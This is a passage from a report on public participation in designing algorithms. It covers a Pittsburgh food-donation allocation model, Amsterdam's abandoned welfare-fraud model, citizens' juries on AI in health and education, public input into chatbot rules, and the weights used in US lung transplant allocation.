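| Inequality between organisations (Gini index: 0 is equal, 100 means one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
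| Median poverty rate in the areas that received food | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, without making drives longer. But the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from participation. Busy dispatchers tended to remember the organisations they had used recently, and a formula written by staff alone might have corrected that just as well. The researchers had also tested the algorithm on old records and not yet in daily use, so no volunteer had to accept a trip and no dispatcher could reject a suggestion.

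The evidence on trust is more direct, though it comes from a small group of volunteers. Participants generally thought the algorithm was fair because they and others had helped to build it, and eight came to see the charity more favourably. One volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that its staff gave little weight to poverty, but this isn't a failure of the method, since what she learned was true.

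The people who eat the food did not take part. The charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers thought these people knew too little about deliveries to judge the trade-offs. Staff from the recipient organisations represented them. All but one of the participants were white. The researchers acknowledged these gaps and planned to include the organisations' clients next time.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair fraud model

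Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers had been making that choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It forecast that the model would save €2.4 million a year and prevent up to 125 people from facing debt collection, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

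Officials knew about the earlier Dutch scandals and took more care. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of recorded addresses. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs that could stand in for ethnicity, such as postcodes. But they trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it still learned from cases that staff had chosen to examine.

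Officials measured fairness by whether wrong flags fell equally on different groups. The model did not use nationality or gender, but in its first test, in May 2022, it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The team also tested the caseworkers, which few agencies do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

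To correct the model, the team used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose investigators had found errors in 40 of 100 cases involving non-Western applicants and 20 of 100 involving Western applicants. The team could count each of those 40 as three-quarters of a case and each of those 20 as one and a half, so that each group had the equivalent of 30 cases with errors. It would then adjust the weights of the error-free cases so that each group still added up to 100.

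After the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women.

### The Participation Council says stop

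The city had also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients and advocates. Officials first presented the plan in autumn 2021 and held two more meetings. Because of the members' feedback, the city reduced the number of inputs and removed some that could cause bias, including age.

The members still objected to the project itself. In March 2022, two months before the first bias results, they advised the city to stop because the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. They added that the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, and then stopped taking part.

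To see why the 3 per cent figure matters, suppose a model screens 1,000 applications, finds 80 per cent of those with a problem and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. These rates are illustrative and do not come from Smart Check.

| | If 3% have a problem | If 15% have a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with a problem | 30 | 150 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 120 |
| Wrong flags | 97 | 85 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 20% | 59% |

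If only fraud counts as a problem, about four in five flags are wrong. For half of the flags to be correct, the model could wrongly flag at most 2.5 per cent of honest applicants. The city's fairness measure doesn't solve this, because a model can spread its wrong flags evenly and still produce far too many.

But Smart Check was meant to find applications with major errors, intentional or not, and those are probably more common than fraud. The right-hand column may therefore be closer to the city's view. Part of the dispute was about the system's purpose. The city said it wanted to keep people from running up debts through mistaken payments. If so, a flag could have led to a phone call and help with the form, but it could instead lead to an investigation, in which officials may demand bank records or visit a person's home.

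### The live pilot

The city went ahead, and its elected council learned of the project only in March 2023, a year after the Participation Council's letter. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing councillors rather than asking them to decide.

In the pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications while caseworkers reviewed the same ones. It flagged more applications than before, although the city had designed it to flag fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding those that needed attention. The bias had also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Journalists who tested the model with the city's help found that it wrongly flagged parents more often too.

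The reversal may have occurred because the team had balanced the model on people whom staff had already chosen to investigate, whereas the pilot covered new applicants in general. There may also have been few enough wrong flags in each group for chance to play a part. Either way, passing a bias test on old records did not guarantee fair results on new applications.

Sources disagree about when the project ended. *Researchworthiness*, the city's official entry for the system in the Algorithm Register, lists a pilot from April to July 2023 and an end date of September 2023. Pulitzer Center reports that Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that the city had decided to stop. These dates could both be right if the city stopped using the model before it made the formal decision. Lighthouse Reports, which took part in the same investigation,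 gives autumn 2024 on its site, probably a mistake for 2023.

Accounts of the results also differ. Open Research Amsterdam, where the city shares its research, says the pilot had "positive results" on the chosen measures and ended because of the city council's concerns. The journalists' account is more convincing because they analysed the model's performance themselves. Groot Wassink later told councillors how hard it would have been to defend a pilot that showed "enormous bias".

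### The officials' defence

After ending the pilot, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, whose decisions had shown bias against women and Dutch nationals in the city's own tests. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a choice. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council's members had always thought so.

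Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have accepted the project. He thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system and too afraid of another scandal. He and others wanted about one more year to improve the model.

Officials had safeguards too. According to the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether each flag was justified, another investigated, and a third made the final decision. The city tested the model on a limited scale and stopped when it failed, which is much better than what happened in Rotterdam. The project cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

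This is a good defence of running a pilot before wider use, but a weaker answer to the Participation Council. Fear of a scandal was reasonable after the childcare-benefit affair, and the members' argument about proportion had nothing to do with emotion. They also wanted the city to deal with problems that more work on the model would not have helped, such as the rising cost of living and the paperwork recipients face. But the failed pilot doesn't prove the members were right about everything, because a more accurate model might have spared some honest applicants an investigation.

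### Advice and vetoes

The Participation Council could give advice but could not veto the project. Officials were free to accept the suggestions that improved the model and set aside the one that would have ended it.

Pandey and Saxena argue that public agencies, even well-intentioned ones, often record participation in forms they can process, such as attendance counts and coded feedback. Agencies can record a request to remove an input this way, but not a demand that they not build the system. They examined 22 documents about police surveillance in Detroit, an Oakland law on public oversight of police technology, and a child-welfare model in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Detroit fully documented its formal consultation but changed nothing as a result. Oakland's law gave the public more influence, but it had an exception for "exigent circumstances" that campaigners immediately recognised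 as a loophole.

They chose these cases to illustrate different parts of their argument, and two of the three concern policing, so the study can't show how common the pattern is. But Amsterdam's case fits the pattern quite well. Open Research Amsterdam lists Smart Check as an example of citizen participation and credits the Participation Council with "valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm". The council's members did improve the design, but they mainly advised against running the experiment at all.

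But a veto could have let fifteen unelected people keep a biased process in place by rejecting every alternative. In a school system, parents who benefit from the current rules could use a veto to block any change. One compromise would be to let officials override such a body only after elected councillors have read its objections and voted in public. In Amsterdam, that would have brought the dispute to the city council a year earlier, before the city had spent more money on the model.

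### How much power participants usually get

Amsterdam gave its participants more influence over the model than most projects do. In the 80 papers that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, every project let participants shape what users would see, such as the explanations of a system's output. Far fewer let them influence its objective:

| What participants could do | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Shape the user interface | 80 |
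| Shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Influence the type of model, its inputs, its objective or its thresholds | 8 |
| Stay involved throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out AI as a solution | 0 |

Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 papers. The zero in the last row may be misleading, because the researchers only looked for papers that described the design of an AI system. If participants had persuaded a team to abandon AI at the start, the team would probably not have written such a paper.

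*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer collection of 131 projects, looks more encouraging. Participants helped define the problem in 85 projects, and communities led 39. But the collection includes only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, which excludes much of what Delgado and colleagues counted. Even in this group, only 16 projects involved participants in training a model and 9 in developing one. WeBuildAI is therefore unusual in letting people set a model's weights.

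There is less evidence about whether participation leads to better systems. *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (Saxena, Chambers and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a research workshop, describes the evidence that participation produces responsible AI as limited. Min Kyung Lee, who led WeBuildAI, is one of the twelve researchers who wrote it. But the proposal also cites recent studies in which comic strips and similar aids helped people give detailed criticism of AI projects. Some participants questioned whether the developers had chosen a problem worth solving, which is the kind of criticism an agency most needs before it picks a target variable.

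### Can participation do harm?

Some critics think bad participation can be worse than none. Delgado and colleagues summarise the work of Mona Sloane and colleagues, who distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label data for an AI company help develop its systems but have no say in what those systems are for. Calling this participation can make a project look more democratic than it is, and may give more power to the people who already control it.

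Abeba Birhane and colleagues similarly write, in a line Delgado and colleagues also quote, that a person can be included in a group "yet not participate". In *Power to the People?* (2022), they add that refusing to take part can itself be a form of participation. The Participation Council's withdrawal is a good example, since its members may have felt that more meetings would only support a project they opposed. But Birhane and colleagues also cite the food-donation service as a case where participation helped build an algorithm that serves a community.

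Developers reply that limited participation is better than nothing. One told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" sometimes meant two hours of people's time. Another said their project had trained models to vote for people because nobody can vote on 100 decisions a day. These constraints are real, especially for patients who are ill or parents who work long hours.

A two-hour session with the public can do harm if an agency then claims that the public has approved its system. Delgado and colleagues recommend that developers state at the start which decisions participants can make and which they can only comment on. That would let people decide whether taking part is worth their time, though it would not give them more power. Saxena and colleagues suggest writing participation into contracts with vendors, for example by requiring workshops with residents. Such a clause would need to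 specify what happens if the residents object. Otherwise, a vendor could meet it by holding the workshops and ignoring the results.

Models that vote for people can also become outdated, because people change their minds. A developer of one such system found that many participants' priorities had changed greatly by the end of the process. A hospital or school using this method would need to let people update their models, and decide what to do with the models of people who had moved away or died.

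### Patients, pupils and parents

Health care is among the most common subjects in Mushkani's collection, which records how people took part but not whether patients fared better. The stand-ins Delgado and colleagues found included actors who played patients for the designers of a health-counselling chatbot, and adults, such as teachers, who played children to help design a robot. Teachers may know what usually confuses a class, but they have to guess whether a pupil would find a robot's praise patronising.

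Lee and colleagues suggest districts could use their method to assign school places. Parents, pupils and teachers could each train a model that weighs distance, siblings and family income, and the district could turn the combined results into priorities. This would address the choice San Francisco found hardest, because people would have to say how much of one goal they would give up for another.

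Schools would be a harder test than food donations, though. Most participants in Pittsburgh agreed that need and distance both mattered, and differed mainly over how to balance them. The researchers had not tried the method with people who were sharply divided. They also argue that participants could hardly manipulate the results, because each model influences many unpredictable decisions, but a parent living next to a popular school can easily predict the effect of a higher weight on distance. A district could limit such manipulation by choosing participants at random from the whole city, or by excluding families who are about to apply.

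Before adopting a school-assignment rule that affected people helped design, a district could run last year's applications through both that rule and one written by its own staff. It could then compare how many poor children each rule would place in the schools they wanted, and how far those children would have to travel. WeBuildAI did not make this kind of comparison, so nobody knows how different the charity's own formula would have been.

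## What can citizens' juries decide about AI in health and schools?

The participants in Pittsburgh and Amsterdam each dealt with one system, and many had a personal stake in it. A citizens' jury brings together members of the general public, usually to advise on a whole field of policy. Juries on AI in health care have mostly said what rules AI should follow and who should enforce them, but seldom what a system should aim at.

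### How a jury works

Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024), in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*, describe a national jury they ran in March and April 2023. They asked under what circumstances, "if any", Australian health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The process took 18 days:

1. **Invitation.** A recruitment agency wrote to 6,000 households, which it picked at random. Only 109 eligible people responded, or 1.8 per cent.
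2. **Selection.** An algorithm drew jurors by lot from those volunteers, with quotas for gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. People who worked in AI or clinical jobs could not take part. Each of the 30 jurors received A$1,015.
3. **Evidence.** Over 15 days online, the jurors watched talks by four experts on medical AI, ordinary diagnosis, and the benefits and harms of AI. They also sent the experts questions, and the answers were posted online, some of them as videos.
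4. **Deliberation.** The jurors then spent three days together in Sydney. Small groups drafted recommendations, and the whole jury revised them.
5. **Vote.** A recommendation needed the support of at least 24 jurors. Two had fallen ill before the Sydney meeting, so in practice this meant 86 per cent of those present.
6. **Report.** The jurors presented their recommendations to the experts and to observers from health organisations, and the researchers published them almost word for word.

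Drawing lots doesn't remove the bias that comes from asking for volunteers, though quotas can reduce it. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives unusually full figures for an assembly that a Swiss technical university held in November 2025. Of the 734 people who answered its survey, 177 were willing to give up four days, and the organisers chose 40 of them. Graduates made up 44 per cent of respondents, 49 per cent of volunteers and 37.5 per cent of the final group. The share of people on the political right fell from 11 per cent of respondents to 7 per cent of volunteers, and the quotas raised it only to 8 per cent. Quotas also can't correct for traits organisers don't measure, such as how much a person already cares about AI.

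### What the health juries asked for

The Australian jury made 15 recommendations, 13 of them unanimously. The first two call for a national charter for AI in health care and an independent body to manage it, with a chair from outside both the health system and the businesses that invest in it. The jurors also wanted AI to perform at least as well as current practice before regulators approve it, and staff to be trained before they use it. Another recommendation would make access to the technology a universal right.

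Ireland's jury on AI in health care met from September to December 2024. IPPOSI, a platform for patient organisations, scientists and industry, chose the 24 jurors from 371 applicants. *IPPOSI Citizens’ Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) reports that jurors voted on a five-point scale: love it, like it, live with it, lament it or loathe it. A recommendation passed if at least 80 per cent could at least live with it, so five jurors could block one if all 24 voted.

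The jury passed 25 recommendations. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* reports that it wanted a statutory regulator to license AI in health care and punish breaches, and a separate commissioner to handle complaints. The jury would let health services use patients' data to train AI unless the patients opted out. It also wanted patients to be able to choose care without AI "where feasible", according to RTÉ's *Call for independent regulator of AI's role in healthcare*. Silicon Republic's *Citizens' jury wants an AI healthcare regulator in Ireland* (2025) adds that the jury wanted national law to close gaps in the EU's AI Act. A proposal to assess the use of AI in mental health treatment failed.

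The table sorts examples from both juries, and from an Irish youth jury on education, by what they would settle.

| Jury | Closest to an objective | Conditions on use | Regulator or official guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, health (2023) | Universal access to AI in health care | At least as accurate as current practice; mandatory reporting of bad outcomes | Charter and independent body |
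| Ireland, health (2024) | Early use of low-risk tools to relieve pressure on services | Right to opt out; plans for AI failures | Statutory regulator and commissioner |
| Ireland, education (2026) | A chatbot that supports learning without replacing critical thinking | Links to sources; no training on the data of under-18s | National guidelines for schools |

Of the 15 Australian recommendations, 11 set conditions, two concern the charter and its governing body, one asks for public education, and one calls for universal access. The last covers who should benefit from AI but not what a model should predict.

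Two of the 11 conditions leave the choice of objective to somebody else. Developers would have to tell the regulator what a system is for, and professional bodies would have to give clear directions about its "intended outcomes". Both would make hidden aims easier to find. But the developer of the American cost model could have met the first requirement by truthfully declaring the model's purpose.

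### Why a broad question produces conditions

A jury asked when it is appropriate to use a technology will naturally answer with conditions. In 2018, a jury of 29 people from England and Wales considered when, if ever, automated decision systems are appropriate to use. Carter and colleagues report that this jury, too, called for oversight, independent evaluation and protection against bias.

Another reason is the range of systems under discussion. The Australian invitation letter mentioned software that searches medical records for dementia, breast scans for cancer and speech for signs of depression. A jury can demand proper testing for all three, but no single target variable would suit them all.

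High voting thresholds probably have the same effect. Suppose the Irish jurors had split 15 to 9 over whether a waiting-list tool should favour the sickest patients or those who would benefit most. Neither option would have passed unless some jurors were willing to accept the one they opposed. A recommendation to be transparent about the tool would not have faced this problem.

The organisers also had some influence. Carter, Aquino and Carolan (2024), in *Supplementary methods and results*, explain that the lead facilitator chose to support general recommendations when the jurors moved beyond diagnosis. They also say that the jurors needed more time to work on the wording and that a less open question might have helped.

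A narrower question can produce an answer developers can build into a system. Suppose software checks 10,000 breast scans, of which 60 show cancer. At one setting, it finds 54 of the cancers and recalls 400 healthy women for more tests. At a stricter setting, it finds 48 and recalls 200. The first setting finds six more cancers but also recalls 200 more healthy women, about 33 for each extra cancer found. Jurors can decide whether the extra cancers found justify the extra recalls without knowing how the software works, and their answer would determine the setting.

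In 2019, two English citizens' juries, with 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry, spent five days considering whether AI should explain its decisions even if that makes them less accurate. Carter and colleagues report that the jurors preferred accuracy in the health scenarios but thought explanations at least as important in those about recruitment and criminal justice.

The jurors weighed accuracy against explanation differently depending on the setting. A rule that every public service must use explainable AI would have gone against what they wanted for health care. However, the organisers framed the question as a trade-off between accuracy and explanation, and a hospital may find a model that offers enough of both.

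Juries can also handle questions about who should get priority. Carter and colleagues list several earlier Australian juries, including two on whether to invite women aged 70 to 74 for breast screening and three on who should get scarce flu vaccine in a pandemic. The AI verdicts therefore probably lack objectives more because of the questions the juries were asked than because of limits in what the public can understand.

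### Few juries on schools

Juries on AI in schools are rare. The most relevant one was among six that the National Youth Council of Ireland ran for 48 people aged 12 to 22 (Murray, 2026, *Irish Young People Decode AI*). Applicants voted on the topics, giving education 105 votes, two fewer than the future of jobs. Health care received 33 and did not get a jury.

Each jury had eight members and met for one day, after an online introduction. An expert spoke and took questions for half an hour, and the jurors spent most of the afternoon on problems and recommendations. The organisers set quotas across all 48 places. They met those for disabled people and early school leavers, but no Travellers or Roma took part, and 24 jurors were aged 15 to 17, twice the target.

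The education jury worried that pupils with access to better AI tools would pull ahead of the rest. It proposed a free, publicly owned chatbot that would support learning without replacing critical thinking or acting as a therapist. This proposal comes closer to an objective than anything the health juries recommended, because it states what the chatbot is for and two things it must not do.

Somebody would still have to decide how to measure "support learning". The Turkish chatbot experiment showed that a chatbot can improve students' practice results but lower their scores on a later test. The jury's concern for critical thinking suggests it would have cared more about the test. A follow-up jury could choose between such measures directly and say how much extra homework help it would give up for better results without AI.

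Other exercises have asked young people about AI, but they were either less formal or about something else. Connected by Data's *What do public attitudes to AI in education teach us about technology* (2024) describes workshops that the UK government commissioned in 2024 to research the attitudes of 72 parents and 36 pupils to AI in education. Civic Tech Field Guide's *The Students' Assembly on Gen AI in Higher Education* (2025) records a two-day meeting of 17 students at the University of Edinburgh. *Gen(Z)AI*, by Hayes, Linley-Mota and colleagues, reports that a Canadian assembly of 100 people aged 17 to 23 dealt with AI and online harms in general.

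### Asking the public how a chatbot should behave

A publicly owned school chatbot would probably run on a general-purpose model, whose developer has already written rules for its behaviour. Two developers have asked the public about such rules.

In 2023, the American company Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked roughly 1,000 Americans how an AI chatbot should behave. Participants voted online on statements and could add their own. They contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a list of principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own.

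Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and compared it with another trained on the company's list. The two did about equally well in tests of language and maths, but the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. The public's answers changed a working model in a way the researchers could measure, which none of the health juries achieved. But it was an experiment, and staff still had to decide which statements to merge and how to word them as principles.

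In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank different answers to contentious requests, then compared their rankings with its published rules, the Model Spec. The participants mostly agreed with the rules. Where they did not, the company changed some passages and declined or postponed other changes. OpenAI uses the revised document to guide training, but unlike Anthropic's experiment, the survey produced no separate model to compare.

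Neither exercise was a jury, because participants did not hear from experts or spend days discussing the trade-offs. The results are closer to considered first reactions. The approach reaches more people than a jury and ties their answers to specific behaviour, but its effect on schools and hospitals is limited. A general rule such as "be impartial" still lets a vendor decide whether its tutor gives hints or answers.

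### What governments did with the verdicts

A health jury has to persuade a government to adopt its recommendations, whereas a developer can adopt the public's suggestions as soon as it likes. The Irish jury sent an open letter to the ministers for health and enterprise in February 2025. On 11 March 2026, the government launched AI for Care, the country's first national strategy for AI in health, which at least formally met the jury's request for a strategy by 2026.

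Ireland might have produced its national AI for Care strategy without the jury. The strategy was already a commitment in the Programme for Government, the governing parties' agreed plan, and work on it had "recently commenced" by April 2025, according to Dáil Éireann's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a record from the lower house of parliament. When the health minister reported on the launch in Dáil Éireann's *Parliamentary Debates* (2026), she credited the Programme for Government and did not mention the jury. The official press release, Department of Health's *Minister for Health publishes Ireland’s first national AI for Care Strategy*, did not mention the jury either.

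Some evidence suggests that the jury influenced the strategy. In *Strategy meets reality* (Ward, 2026), a partner at the consulting firm EY writes that the strategy is "grounded in" the jury's recommendations. Richard Greene, a senior official at the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services, sat on the jury's oversight panel and later spoke in support of the strategy. Some of the strategy's principles also match the jury's wishes, including transparency and a "human in the loop" (HSE, *Launch of AI For Care 2026-2030, first national AI strategy for healthcare*, 2026). But these principles are common, and the working group behind the strategy had over 30 stakeholders, including patient representatives, according to OECD's *AI for Care* (2026).

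The jury had less success with its more demanding requests, which included a dedicated regulator with legal powers. HIQA, the independent body that sets standards for Irish health care, has published national guidance on AI to promote good practice. Ireland has named the HSE and the medicines regulator to enforce the EU's AI Act in health care, according to the law firm Beauchamps. The HSE uses AI itself, so it is not the independent regulator the jurors wanted. They also wanted national law to go further than the AI Act, but HIQA says the bill that passed the upper house in July 2026 applies the Act "without adding national requirements".

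Australia's jury has fewer documented results. The University of Wollongong's *National Australian Citizens’ Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare* lists two: a 12-member consumer panel on AI, and an invitation for Stacy Carter, who led the jury, to join a New South Wales health taskforce and help put the recommendations into practice. Both allow the jury's ideas to be considered, but neither is the national charter the jury wanted.

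Governments have good reasons not to follow every verdict. They have to pay for the recommendations and answer to voters, and a jury of 24 can't bind a parliament. But a government that ignores a jury without explanation gives people little reason to serve on the next one. Governments could promise in advance to respond publicly to each recommendation by a set deadline. A 2026 report goes further and recommends a permanent, properly funded UK assembly on AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

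### Framing and cost

Organisers can steer a jury by choosing the question, the witnesses and the reading material. A research grant for work on diagnosis and screening shaped the question put to the Australian jury. All four expert witnesses also co-authored the study that reported the verdict. In Ireland, Microsoft's national technology officer wrote the briefing papers for the youth juries. The organisers justified this as a way to include industry's view.

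The verdicts suggest that jurors did not simply absorb these views, since they include proposals that large software companies would not obviously favour. The Australian jurors went well beyond diagnosis and asked the government to consider free, open-source software so that the public, rather than private companies, would own the technology. The youth jury on the environment wanted to keep limits on new data centres, and the education jury wanted a publicly owned chatbot.

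The Australian organisers also had safeguards. The four experts reviewed one another's talks, and an independently chaired group with members from industry, regulators, consumers and clinicians discussed the question in advance. But organisers can also frame a question by leaving things out, which is harder to detect. If nobody tells jurors that a tool could predict either cost or illness, they are unlikely to ask which it should predict. A second jury with different witnesses would be a useful check. Carter and colleagues ran only one, and say that reviewers and audiences have since questioned whether a single jury is trustworthy.

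A second jury would cost more. Ireland's health jury received a grant of €59,976, according to Research Ireland's *Creating a 'learning' health system*, or about €2,500 per juror. Members of the Australian jury received about A$30,000 in total, not counting flights, hotels and the time of six researchers. These sums are small compared with the cost of a failed system. Amsterdam spent roughly nine times the Irish grant on a fraud model that it abandoned after a pilot.

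A hospital that uses dozens of models can't hold a jury for each. It could reserve juries for choices that many hospitals face, such as how many needless recalls to accept for each extra cancer found. A national health service could put that question to two juries, publish both answers and require its hospitals to explain any threshold that differs from them.

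## How are the aims of organ allocation set in public?

The people who write the rules for allocating donated organs have to say how much one goal should count against another, because an organ that goes to one patient is lost to all the others. Citizens' juries have rarely had to do this. Transplant services have ranked patients by formula for decades. They publish the formulas, argue about them and revise them, which makes organ allocation the longest-running case of people openly choosing a health algorithm's objective.

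Most of these systems use a fixed formula rather than machine learning. The formula combines facts such as blood type and distance with estimates of patients' survival, which statisticians make from the records of earlier patients. The designers still have to choose target variables and weights, as the builders of a machine-learning model do.

### Who writes the American rules

Congress set up the American system in the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984, and a federal regulation called the Final Rule limits what an allocation policy may do. Within those limits, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the policies. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (2024) describes a workforce of volunteers, drawn from clinicians and patients, who work with professional staff. A policy normally goes through these steps:

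1. A committee of volunteers for the organ in question drafts a proposal.
2. The OPTN publishes it and invites comments from anyone.
3. The committee reads the comments and settles the final version.
4. The OPTN's board, which also considers the comments, votes on it.
5. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, oversees the network and can direct it to act.

On paper, this meets much of what accountability for reasonableness demands, since the reasons are public and people can challenge them.

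Until 2023, the rules for lungs sorted patients into groups, such as those within 250 nautical miles who had the donor's blood type, and then ranked the patients in each group. A very ill patient just outside that distance could rank behind a healthier one just inside it. In 2018, the network decided to replace such boundaries with an overall score for each patient, an approach it calls continuous distribution. Lungs were the first organ to get such a score, as OPTN (2021) explained when it put the policy to its board.

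### How the lung score works

The score runs from 0 to 100 and adds up points for five goals. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the original weights and those that replaced them in 2026:

| Goal | What earns points | Weight, 2023 | Weight, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Few expected days of life in the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | Many expected days of life in the five years after it | 25 | 23.6 |
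| Biological disadvantage | Blood type, antibodies or height that rule out many donors | 15 | 14.2 |
| Access | Joining the list before age 18 (20 points in 2023) or having once donated an organ (5 points) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Efficiency | A short distance between the donor's hospital and the patient's | 10 | 15 |

For each item, the patient gets a rating between 0 and 1, and the formula multiplies the rating by the weight. The rating for survival after transplant is the expected number of days divided by 1,826, the number of days in five years. The rating for urgency follows a curve. If d is the number of days a patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant, then:

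urgency rating = (25^(1 − d/365) − 1)/24

Under the 2023 weights, a patient gains about 1 point when expected survival falls from 300 days to 250, and about 6 points when it falls from 100 days to 50. According to HRSA's guide to the score, the designers chose this curve to separate the most urgent patients from the rest. Choosing the curve is as much a judgement about fairness as choosing the weights.

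Suppose a pair of lungs suits two adults, Ines and Jack. Both have type O blood, and neither has donated an organ. Ines can expect to live 100 days of the next year without a transplant and 1,200 days of the five years after one. Jack can expect to live 250 days without a transplant and 1,300 after one, over the same periods. Ines's hospital is 800 nautical miles from the donor, and Jack's is 40. The table leaves out points for height and antibodies, which are the same for both, and uses the current distance scale throughout, so only the weights change.

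| Points | Ines, 2023 weights | Jack, 2023 weights | Ines, 2026 weights | Jack, 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 9.74 | 1.83 | 9.20 | 1.73 |
| Survival after transplant | 16.43 | 17.80 | 15.52 | 16.81 |
| Blood type | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.72 | 4.72 |
| Efficiency | 4.50 | 9.84 | 6.75 | 14.76 |
| Total | 35.67 | 34.47 | 36.19 | 38.02 |

Ines gets the first offer under the 2023 weights, but Jack gets it if efficiency counts for 15 points and the other factors count for less to compensate. Ines is still by far the more urgent patient, and she may not live long enough to get many more offers.

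### Asking people to compare goals in pairs

The network chose the weights using the analytic hierarchy process, in which participants compare two goals at a time and say which matters more, and by how much. Suppose someone thinks urgency matters twice as much as survival after transplant, and survival twice as much as efficiency. If their answers are consistent, urgency matters four times as much as efficiency, and the weights are in the ratio 4:2:1, or 57, 29 and 14 per cent. The Borda count used for food donations in Pittsburgh records only the order of people's preferences, so it would lose how much more one goal matters to them than another.

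The OPTN opened the exercise to anyone during a comment period from August to October 2020. Nearly 200 people took part, and they were self-selected rather than drawn by lot. People who worked in transplantation outnumbered patients. OPTN (2020) records that 44 per cent of participants were professionals at transplant hospitals and 9 per cent worked for the organisations that recover organs from donors, while 31 per cent were patients.

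Their answers guided the weights but did not determine them. The lung committee discussed the results and prepared to repeat the exercise itself later that month. Staff at UNOS, the non-profit that ran the network under contract, also analysed thousands of past organ offers to work out which preferences the existing rules implied. According to Valapour and colleagues, several rounds of such analysis led to weights of 15 per cent for biological disadvantage and 20 per cent for access. The committee wanted more evidence before it set the weights for urgency, survival and efficiency, so the researchers simulated different weights and compared the effects on deaths, survival and transplant programmes. The final policy kept biological disadvantage at 15 per cent and raised access to 25 per cent.

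Simulation was a sensible addition, because a person can say that urgency matters more than distance without knowing how many deaths a change of five points would cause. But using it also means that nobody can treat the final weights as the public's answer, because the committee decided how far to move from the starting point that participants supplied.

### Corrections after launch

The OPTN had forecast that the score would reduce deaths on the waiting list and the share of lung recoveries that require a flight. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the first studies, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no drop in short-term survival after transplant. Access also seems to have improved for short patients and women. These studies mostly compare periods before and after the change, and surgeons were also using more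 donors and better technology by then, so the score may not account for all of the improvement.

A fault in the new score appeared within months. Patients with type O blood can take lungs only from type O donors, who are about half of all donors, while type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type. The old rules gave priority to patients with the same blood type as the donor, but the new score did not. In a comment on the OPTN's page, Neeraj Sinha recalls that the transplant rate for type O patients fell unexpectedly because the simulations had underestimated the effect. The network raised type O patients' points in September 2023, and their transplant rate improved.

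The next correction was much more contentious. In October 2025, HRSA reported that more organs were going out of sequence, to someone other than the next patient on the list, and that the rise for lungs coincided with the new score. This affects the objective as well as logistics, because if coordinators often skip down the list, the published weights no longer describe who gets the lungs.

HRSA directed the network to respond, and the board asked the lung committee for options. The committee had little time for modelling. OPTN (2025) records what it found:

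- Raising the weight on efficiency above 15 per cent went with more deaths on the waiting list.
- A weight of 15 per cent, with a new distance scale, would shorten journeys and avoid most of the harm to children and type O patients.
- Short patients remained at particular risk.

On 20 November 2025, the board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight to 15 per cent. It used an emergency procedure, so public comment came after the vote instead of before it. The new weights took effect in May 2026, and comments closed on 3 July.

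Patient groups objected to both the change and the procedure. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Understanding Recent Lung Allocation Policy Updates* includes a letter, supported by 17 other patient groups, that described the lung committee as unanimously opposed. The board's record shows that committee members were unanimously uncomfortable with changing the score while out-of-sequence offers were already falling, but that they also voted 9 to 0, with 3 abstentions, for the 15 per cent option if the board insisted on acting. The foundation's complaint about the order of events is stronger, because it is hard to see why the new weights could wait until May if the problem was urgent enough to skip prior comment in November.

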